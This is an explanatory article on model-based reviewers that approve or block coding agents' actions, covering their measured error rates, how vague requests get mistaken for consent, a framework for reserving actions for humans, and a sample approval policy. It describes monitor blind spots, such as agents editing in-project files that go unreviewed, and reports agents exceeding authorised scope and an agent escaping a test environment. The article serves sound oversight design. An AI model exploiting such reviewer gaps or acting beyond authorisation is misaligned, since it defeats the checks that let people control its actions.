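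After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The user usually doesn't have to do anything. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

An unattended run has nobody to ask, so the original version ended it when it reached either limit. The current version instead blocks the action and lets the agent keep working, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This prevents one false alarm from ending a long job, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts. If a reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would get through 84% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because a reviewer that has blocked one deletion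 will probably block a similar one.

### How Auto-review decides

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI added at the edge of Codex's sandbox in April:

1. The agent works inside the sandbox without any review.
2. To do something outside it, such as reaching a website or editing a file elsewhere, the agent has to make a request. Some MCP tools also need approval.
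3. The request goes to a separate agent instead of the user. This reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.
4. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason.

The Codex reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's product guide, *Auto-review*, it gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can detect from an earlier output that a database is live, which Claude Code's reviewer can't do, but it also receives any instructions an attacker has planted in those outputs. The Codex reviewer can also look things up itself, although it rarely does.

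After a denial, the agent must not seek the same result in another way. It must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex counts denials separately for each user message and interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

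Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped for the user after the other three, so interruptions fell from 720 to three.

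The sandbox also limits what the reviewer can catch. Deleting `.env.old`, the leftover file that held the only copy of some production credentials, would normally happen inside the project, so Auto-review would never check it. Production systems are usually reached over the network, so an action on them would have to go through the reviewer unless somebody had written a rule to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

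### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic measured auto mode at launch on three sets of actions, and reported how the fast filter would have done by itself:

| Test | Number of actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic staff: wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions: missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

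The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. This is probably a good trade for everyday coding. An organisation protecting a production database might prefer to use the filter's decision, since a missed deletion could destroy the data, which is worse than losing a few minutes to a needless block.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on its set of real overeager actions, so the filter would probably do worse than 6.6% on new cases.

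When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most blocks mistaken. Suppose ten of 10,000 calls are overeager. At its error rates at launch, auto mode would block about eight of them and miss two, but it would also block about 40 harmless calls, so only one block in six would be justified. Users who learn that blocks are usually mistaken may start to override them as automatically as people click through ordinary approval prompts.

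Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many cases there were. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so some of the 0.9% it denied may have been correct denials.

These figures can't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions while OpenAI's cases were synthetic. The 90.3% also leaves out harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never sees.

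### Mistaking a vague request for consent

Anthropic examined what auto mode had missed and found that in most cases the reviewer had recognised the danger. It had then accepted something in the conversation that resembled permission, without checking whether that permission covered the action.

In Anthropic's example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request). Suppose its branch has a dozen untidy commits. The agent combines them into one and force-pushes the result, which drops a commit that a colleague added that morning.

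The reviewer must judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user permitted it. It correctly recognizes that the force-push is dangerous because it overwrites shared history. Combining commits is a common way to clean up a pull request, so the user's request seems to cover the action, and the reviewer allows it. But the user may only have wanted the description corrected, and said nothing about replacing history. An earlier approval can also mislead the reviewer if it treats the user's agreement to one force-push as permission for the next.

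Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt, because users leave most steps unstated. Someone who asks for a bug fix doesn't list the files to edit or the tests to run, so a reviewer that required explicit consent for each step would block nearly all useful work.

The current rules require specific authorisation from the user only for dangerous kinds of action. Force-pushes, production deployments and database migrations are blocked by default unless the user's message directly and specifically describes the action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Stricter rules apply whatever the user says. By default they cover sending sensitive data out, and an organisation can add other actions, such as deleting production data. Anthropic didn't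 say in its August announcement how far the newer rules have reduced the 17%.

A specific request from the user makes approval much more likely. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every tested call that the user's own message asked for. This is reasonable if the reviewer's job is to keep the agent within the user's wishes, but it gives little protection against the user's own mistakes. An engineer who writes "drop the bookings table on db-2", believing that db-2 is a test server, has given the consent the reviewer checks for. A colleague asked to approve the command might know that db-2 is live.

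### Results on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tests auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target or scope is not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four kinds of operations work. In one prompt, the user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The user owns `job-dev-4812-a`, but `job-dev-4812-s`, which has the same ticket number, belongs to someone else.

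The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. The researchers compared each one with a fixed list of what the user had authorised:

| Task | Unauthorised actions that auto mode allowed | Authorised actions that auto mode blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel computing jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete git branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
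| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All tasks | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Part of the 81.0% comes from actions the reviewer never saw. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited those files directly. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, so all 51 unauthorised edits went through. The reviewer did see the other 160 actions. It allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%).

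Few companies keep a live job list in a project file, so the editing gap is probably smaller in practice. It matters more for teams that describe their infrastructure in files and have a program apply every change. Usually an edit takes effect only after a push or a command, and auto mode reviews those steps. But auto mode now allows pushes to a project's main branch by default, though it still checks for secrets and certain other dangers. If a team's software releases whatever reaches the main branch, the agent could change production with an edit and a push. The team should protect that branch or require a person's approval for the push.

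The 70.3% is harder to dismiss. It results partly from hiding tool results, since the reviewer couldn't check the job list to see who owned `job-dev-4812-s`. As Wu and colleagues found with build scripts, a reviewer that reads only the command can miss what it will affect. A person shown the same command without the owner's name might do no better. Ji and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show whether auto mode is better or worse than a human approver on these requests.

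The reviewer was stricter in production but not much more accurate. On low-risk systems, it allowed 59 of 67 unauthorised actions and blocked 6 of 65 authorised ones. On high-risk systems, such as a production job queue, it allowed 56 of 75 unauthorised actions and blocked 16 of 46 authorised ones. It also detected commands that affected many things at once more readily than precise commands aimed at the wrong thing, though the mix of tasks may explain some of the difference.

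The agent completed 32.8% of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without it, a difference of four tasks. The researchers ran each prompt once and used a model to judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of those judgments agreed with 44.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic used accidents from ordinary work. Their results are also for auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since added default blocks for commands on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named, and for deleting databases and similar resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Both blocks should help with tasks like the ones Ji and colleagues tested.

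Agents also most need checking when requests are vague. In the larger study of operations work by Ji and colleagues, which had no reviewer to check the agents' actions, the agents acted on a wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Naming the exact job, branch or database in the request helps both the agent and its reviewer, and takes the user a few seconds.

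### Harm in real sessions

The best evidence about auto mode in ordinary use comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

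Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those are harmful. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged, the share is only 2.4%, even though auto mode hasn't reduced serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

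Users also chose their mode, because auto mode was still optional. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause production-level harm. That can't easily explain why Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, including the lower ones, but a difference in flagging could.

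Session length may bias the comparison the other way. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, so an auto mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong. On balance, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode does better than the way most people use prompts. It provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with an engineer who reads every request.

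### Which mode people now get

Auto mode began as an option and is now the default for most Claude Code users. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

According to the latest version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward. This applies to every plan, including those for large companies, though administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off. A company that wrote its approval policy in early 2026 and never set a mode may therefore have a model approving actions that it expected a person to see.

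Auto-review has to be turned on. It then answers approval requests that would otherwise go to the user, including those for MCP tools labelled destructive. If an organisation relies on those requests as its human approval step, a person no longer approves the actions Auto-review handles. OpenAI released a new version around the beginning of August, so the error rates from April may no longer hold.

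### Keeping a person for production changes

Neither company claims its reviewer is sufficient for the most serious actions. At launch, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had skipped permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approved each action themselves. It said auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The August announcement again advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

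Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Testers who attacked the two reviewers got some harmful actions past each.

OpenAI uses Auto-review internally as one control among several. It also requires staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, restricts which sites Codex can reach, blocks some dangerous commands by rule and keeps logs that its security team can examine (OpenAI, 2026). Some of Anthropic's customers add fixed rules too. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid recursive deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

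An organisation can use an "ask" rule to make Claude Code get a person's approval before running particular commands, even in auto mode. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" is less reliable. The reviewer treats that message as a reason to block deployment, but Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation.

With an ask rule, the person's decision appears to replace the model's check instead of adding to it, because Claude Code applies its rules before the reviewer and the first match settles the action. A tired engineer could approve something that the model would have blocked. To get both checks, the organisation can leave the command to auto mode and put the human approval in a separate gateway that holds the production credentials. The model can then block the call first, and a person decides on anything it allows.

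In response to the August announcement, Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

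## Deciding which actions to reserve for a human

An agent that can't reach anything valuable needs no approver, but a company that wants an agent to repair its live systems has to give it some dangerous access and then choose which actions need human approval. Model reviewers already stop most clearly dangerous commands, and people catch few of the ones that models miss, so the company needs a good reason to require human approval too.

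### The case for asking a person

Wrongly approving a deletion usually does far more harm than wrongly refusing one. If an engineer wrongly refuses a request to delete some old bookings, the bookings take up disk space for another day, whereas a wrong approval may permanently delete live bookings. An approver who refuses ten useful deletions to stop one disastrous one can still save the company money. This argument depends on refusals doing little harm, which is usually true of deletions but often false during an outage.

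An irreversible error also can't be fixed with information that arrives later. Suppose an agent removes 4,000 customer accounts that look abandoned, and three days later a colleague remembers that half of them belong to ski shops that close every summer. The colleague's information helps only if the accounts still exist. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on how much of software security AI should run by itself, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Asking for approval helps partly because it delays the action, which gives colleagues time to speak up even if the approver knows no more than the agent.

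One error can also spread through many agents. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform. They warn that a compromised tool or an overly broad credential template on such a platform would affect every agent at once. 500 agents with the same instructions could misunderstand a clean-up policy and delete the wrong records in every department within a minute, whereas an employee who made the same mistake would affect only one department. Requiring approval slows this down, but someone who receives 500 identical requests may approve them all without checking. A limit that halts every agent after the first few deletions would probably work better.

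A model reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both come from the same developer. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from older research on software reliability:

chance that an error gets through = (agent's average error rate × reviewer's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the agent and the reviewer tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent makes errors on 1% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, and the reviewer misses 5% of the errors on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones. Multiplying the average rates, 5% and 20%, gives an uncaught error on 1% of tasks. The true figure is 1.6%, because the reviewer is weakest where the agent makes most of its errors.

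A person is trained differently from the model and so may fail on different tasks. Ghanem expects this but says organisations have to measure it. Anthropic's experiment isn't encouraging, because people caught a smaller share of the commands the model missed than of those it blocked. Ghanem also recommends that approvers record their own judgment before they see the model's, because people who read a verdict first tend to adopt it.

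Finally, someone has to be accountable for the outcome. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority holds firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy one, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. When several agents share a payments task, an error can be hard to trace to any one of them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. A recorded approval at least identifies who approved the action.

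But the named approver may be an engineer who had ten seconds and little information, while nobody mentions the manager who gave the agent its access. Ghanem argues that people must decide what a system is for, answer for it and be able to stop it, but that none of this requires them to approve individual actions. Accountability is therefore a better reason to name an owner of the policy than to add approval prompts.

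### Objections to the rule, with replies

People miss most of the dangers that researchers plant in long streams of requests, so an approval may provide little except reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers lose their skills. They also warn that, because developers train models on human feedback, careless oversight could reinforce the behaviour that people should have stopped.

The best reply to this objection is to require human approval for far fewer actions. Ghanem predicts that letting the agent act within limits and auditing a sample afterwards will catch more errors than approving each action when there are many requests. Nobody has tested this prediction on agents, and an audit comes too late for an irreversible action. But sampled audits could replace most approvals of reversible actions, which would leave the approver fresher for the rest. The objection is strong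 when a human must approve everything, but much weaker when the human approves only a few irreversible production actions a week.

Asking for approval also costs money and delays work. In OpenAI's illustration, manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of 10,000 actions. At $3 each, those prompts would cost $2,160, not counting the work that stops while the agent waits. Trębacz and colleagues object that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes for permission to open google.com, but that isn't an irreversible production action. Few irreversible actions are urgent. If an agent proposes to purge old accounts at 2 a.m., the purge can wait until the engineer is at work. Delay is a serious objection when something is already going wrong, as in the outage described below.

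Frequent prompts also drive users to switch protection off. Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts Codex without its sandbox or its prompts. An organisation can put the approval step in a gateway that users can't disable. That works for production systems, but an annoyed engineer can still paste the agent's command into a terminal and run it. So the organisation also has to keep prompts rare enough that people tolerate them.

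People can supervise an agent just as closely with fewer approval prompts. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

A more basic objection is that the rule will soon be out of date. Trębacz and colleagues write that developers should aim for agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. In April 2026 they said this was not yet possible, though a footnote suggested it might be by late 2026. If an agent is as careful as a good engineer, requiring it to ask for approval seems arbitrary.

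But many companies don't let even a good employee delete a production database or release a large payment alone, so an agent with an employee's permissions would still face those checks. The comparison with employees is also doubtful. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, suggested in a June draft that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board dropped the idea in its final guidance on October 15 and warned instead that agents don't reason like humans. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

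Bengio and colleagues propose a middle course in which agents earn autonomy by showing that they are reliable. Reliability is hard to show for rare actions. If an agent completes n independent actions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 faultless actions. A company with two irreversible production actions a week would need about 29 years to reach that number. Hsu and colleagues also say that a model update can void earlier evidence. Rehearsals on copies of the system can provide evidence faster, provided that the copies resemble production closely enough.

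### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem's framework limits how far an organisation may automate an action, based on five properties:

- **Consequence** is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- **Verifiability** is whether something independent of the agent can check the result. A script that confirms that every row due for deletion also exists in an archive is a strong check. A second opinion from a model with similar training is a weak one.
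- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads, or whether the action changes the safeguards themselves. An agent that closes accounts in response to emails is highly exposed, because anyone can send an email.

The properties determine the highest level of autonomy allowed:

| Level | Who decides | When Ghanem allows it |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The agent, and people hear afterwards or not at all | Undo is automatic and fast, harm is low, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence |
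| L3 | The agent, within limits that a person set in advance and with someone able to stop it | The action is easy to undo or to check and too urgent for review, or it meets all but one of the L4 conditions |
| L2 | A person approves each action | Harm is high or undo is difficult, and there is time for an informed review |
| L1 | A person decides and acts on the agent's advice | No good independent check exists, and either harm or exposure to attackers is high |

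Below these is L0, where a person does the work. Some decisions are always reserved for people, including whether to change the agent's limits, retrain a model or remove a safeguard.

An action can fit two rows. For example, permanently deleting customer data without an independent check meets the conditions for both L2 and L1. Since the levels are maximums, the stricter one should apply and a person would run the deletion, which is stricter than the usual approval rule. The framework can also be more lenient than that rule. It lets an agent disconnect a production computer without asking if the company has a tested, automatic way to reconnect it.

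Ghanem leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low" and reports no experiment testing whether the framework reduces harm. The framework's main practical benefit is that it considers urgency and danger separately, whereas the usual rule makes a dangerous action wait for human approval no matter how little time there is.

### When waiting destroys data

Suppose a faulty release of car rental software starts overwriting the pick-up dates of 40 bookings a minute, and the company has no other record of the old dates. The engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem. An agent that waits for the engineer causes irreversible harm, because the company loses the dates of 600 bookings in that time.

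The agent could take three actions:

| | Pause all changes to bookings | Return to the previous release | Restore last night's backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Nobody can book for a while | Small, if the old release still works with the database | Today's valid bookings disappear |
| Reversibility | One command ends the pause | The agent can install the new release again | Nobody can rebuild every lost booking |
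| Time-criticality | Very high | High until the pause, then moderate | Low after the pause |
| Verifiability | A script can confirm that bookings have stopped changing | The usual tests can run at once | No script knows which of today's changes customers wanted |
| Adversarial exposure | Someone who fakes the alert can stop sales | An old security hole may reopen | An intruder could use it to erase traces of today's activity |
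| Highest level | L3 | L3 | L1 |

The pause makes the rest of the decision much easier because it gives an engineer time to consider the backup. The company still loses sales every minute, but it loses no more dates now that the bookings have stopped changing. In an emergency, an agent should therefore look for a reversible step that stops the damage and leave the irreversible repair to a person.

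Sometimes an agent can stop irreversible harm only by taking an irreversible action. For example, a server may be leaking customer records, and the agent can stop the leak only by shutting the server down, which erases an hour of unsaved work on its temporary disk. Ghanem would not let the agent do this, because actions approved in advance must be reversible and any others must either wait or be unavailable to the agent. But the leak can't be undone either. If the company would always rather lose an hour's work than its customers' records, it makes sense to authorize the agent in advance to shut the server down.

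A person who decides beforehand is still in charge and has time to think. Hsu and colleagues' highest tier of autonomy works this way. For example, a bank's card-fraud system accepts or declines payments within milliseconds, but software blocks anything outside preset rules, and the system has a tested safe state to fall back on.

A company can approve irreversible actions in advance. The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Before each month's run, the head of human resources issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Special hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The case study gives no error rates, and a wrong payment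 could still go through if the total stays below the maximum.

For the faulty release, an advance approval could contain the following:

- **Trigger:** a monitoring system that the agent can't edit reports more than 20 unexplained date changes a minute.
- **Permitted steps:** pause changes to bookings, then return to the release immediately before the current one.
- **Limits:** the agent may do this once in 24 hours, and only an engineer may end the pause.
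- **Notice:** the system phones the engineer as soon as the procedure starts.
- **If a step fails:** the agent keeps the pause in place and does nothing else.
- **Expiry:** the approval lapses after three months, or earlier if the structure of the database changes.

Without the daily limit, an attacker who learned the trigger could close the shop repeatedly. The approval expires because rolling back to the previous release may corrupt the database in June even if it was harmless in March. The team should rehearse the whole procedure on a copy before relying on it.

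Official advice is generally to stop when in doubt. IMDA suggests refusing an action if the human supervisors can't be reached, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants agents to stop and escalate in uncertain situations. Approving an action in advance is compatible with both, because the agent already has permission. The directorate also recommends designing agents to keep some functions when others fail, which suits a service that has to keep running.

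### What a human review is worth

Once a model has reviewed an action, asking a person as well pays for itself when:

chance that the action is wrong × model's miss rate × human catch rate on those misses × loss > cost of asking

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, the model misses 11% of the wrong ones and a prompt costs $3, or two minutes of an engineer who costs $90 an hour. If the engineer catches 5.2% of what the model missed, as Anthropic's testers did, the review is worth $3 when the possible loss is about $524,000:

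$3 ÷ (0.001 × 0.11 × 0.052) ≈ $524,000

If the engineer catches 60%, the break-even loss falls to about $45,000. These inputs are illustrative, and the 60% is particularly generous. Yan's participants caught that share of all overreach, but the actions a model misses may be harder to spot.

The model reviewer makes a large difference to these results. If no model had checked the action and the engineer stopped 13.6% of wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did overall, asking the engineer would be worth the cost when the potential loss exceeded about $22,000. A company that adds a model reviewer can therefore remove many of its requests for human approval.

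Doubling any input on the left of the inequality has the same effect, since the formula multiplies them all. In practice, some inputs vary much more than others. The next table starts from the $524,000 case and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20 | $52 million to $10,500 |
| Cost of asking | $1 to $30 | $175,000 to $5.2 million |
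| Human catch rate | 5.2% to 60% | $524,000 to $45,000 |
| Model's miss rate | 11% to 70% | $524,000 to $82,000 |

The chance that the action is wrong matters most. It could differ by a factor of thousands between a routine restart and a bulk deletion based on a vague request, and no company has published a figure for either. It is also the input a policy can change most easily, by choosing which actions to ask about. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer denied 0.07% of all actions but nearly 1% of those that tried to leave the sandbox. If denials are a rough guide to wrong actions, asking only about actions that try to leave the sandbox cuts the break-even loss to about $52,000 at the low catch rate and $4,500 at the high one.

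The loss in the formula should include only what the company can't get back. If a deletion would destroy $400,000 worth of records but the company can restore them for $5,000, the loss is $5,000 plus any harm during the restoration. A tested backup therefore often removes the need for an approval prompt.

The formula leaves out some drawbacks of asking, such as delay, wrong refusals and the attention each prompt takes from the next. It also leaves out the benefit of making a ruinous loss less likely. At the low catch rate, reviewing an action that could destroy $300,000 worth of data saves $1.72 on average, less than the $3 the review costs. A company with $200,000 in the bank should still ask, because it wouldn't survive the loss. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, although the premiums cost more than the average payout.

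### What official texts require

The main official texts generally call for organisations to choose some actions for human approval and to make sure that people can intervene in the rest. None of them requires a person to approve every action.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match each system's risk, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

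Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human confirmation only for matches from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt. Providers of other high-risk systems can choose the oversight measures. In practice, a high-risk system that takes irreversible actions may still need a delay or an approval step, because later review can't undo them.

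These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III. Those uses include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, the duties now begin in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An agent that maintains a car rental company's database would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to it.

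Singapore's framework is much closer to the approval rule, although it is guidance and not a law. IMDA says that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. It suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
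- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal
- anything that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

The framework's category of irreversible actions isn't limited to production. Its second checkpoint, read literally, would cover every email an agent sends, but IMDA offers the checkpoints as examples that organisations can adapt.

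In one of its case studies, Tencent applies the idea loosely. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for the user's approval before it runs a shell command, but that approval can be permanent for the project or command. Tencent partly makes up for this by requiring fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has allowed similar ones before.

In banking, the Financial Stability Board's October text calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The June draft, which was not binding, gave transactions above a certain value as an example, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on high-impact actions comes closest to the everyday rule, but it too leaves the choice of actions to system designers or operators.

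Bengio and colleagues go further than most regulators and write that humans become unable to approve each action as agents take on longer tasks. They compare official texts and find more agreement on the power to stop an agent. For example, China's AI safety framework requires "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations.

### A sample policy for a small company

The policy below is for an invented company that sells booking software and has 12 employees, two of them engineers. The company has a model reviewer, backups in a separate account, and a gateway that holds the production credentials. "Loss" means what the company could not recover.

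| Route | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Run alone | Read code and non-sensitive data; edit project files; do anything in a disposable sandbox | The agent can't change production or release code this way |
| Run and notify | Hide up to 100 records with a 30-day undo; deploy to staging; carry out an emergency procedure approved in advance | The agent can undo it alone, or a person has accepted the loss beforehand |
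| Model review | Run commands outside the sandbox; answer one customer's email; refund up to $50, with a daily total of $500 | Loss below $5,000 |
| One human | Deploy to production; change the structure of the live database; email all customers; export personal data; change someone's access | Loss of $5,000 to $100,000, or serious temporary harm |
| Two humans | Permanently delete customer data; move the live database to another provider | Loss above $100,000, or one that could close the company |
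| Never | Delete backups or logs; turn off a safeguard; change its own permissions or this policy | The agent's credentials don't allow it |

The $5,000 limit comes from the calculation above, which assumes that 1% of these requests are wrong and that the approver catches 60% of the errors the model misses. A company that trusts its approvers less would set a higher limit, because each approval prompt would prevent less harm. It would spend the money saved on backups and delays.

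A second approver helps only by catching what the first one missed. On the same assumptions, asking a second person who catches 60% of those misses is worth the cost when the loss at stake is above about $11,000. If they catch only 5.2%, the threshold rises to $131,000. Two colleagues who read the same request will often overlook the same thing, so the policy sets the threshold for requiring a second approver near the top of that range. Either approver can refuse, and each answers before seeing the other's decision. Because there are only two engineers, the founder has to be able to act as an approver, and a deletion waits if one of the two approvers is on holiday.

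The strict rule reserves irreversible actions, including emails, for human approval, but the company lets a model review single emails. It makes this exception because one wrong reply will rarely cost it $5,000, and an engineer who had to approve every reply would soon stop reading them. A person still reviews any email that has an attachment or contains another customer's details.

The table also needs some general rules:

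1. If an action fits two routes, the stricter one applies.
2. If nobody has confirmed which environment an action will change, it counts as production.
3. Small actions count together, so the 101st hidden record in a day goes to a person.
4. The model reviewer checks an action before any human does, and a person can't override its refusal without giving a written reason.
5. If nobody answers a request, the gateway refuses it.
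6. One named person owns the policy and reviews it whenever the company changes the agent's model, tools or credentials.

The owner should also check whether engineers are reviewing requests before approving them. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate proves little by itself, but approvals of database changes within three seconds suggest that engineers aren't reviewing them carefully. Occasional harmless test requests are a more direct check. If the engineers start receiving several requests a day, the owner should first look for actions that the company can make reversible, and raise the limits only if there are none.
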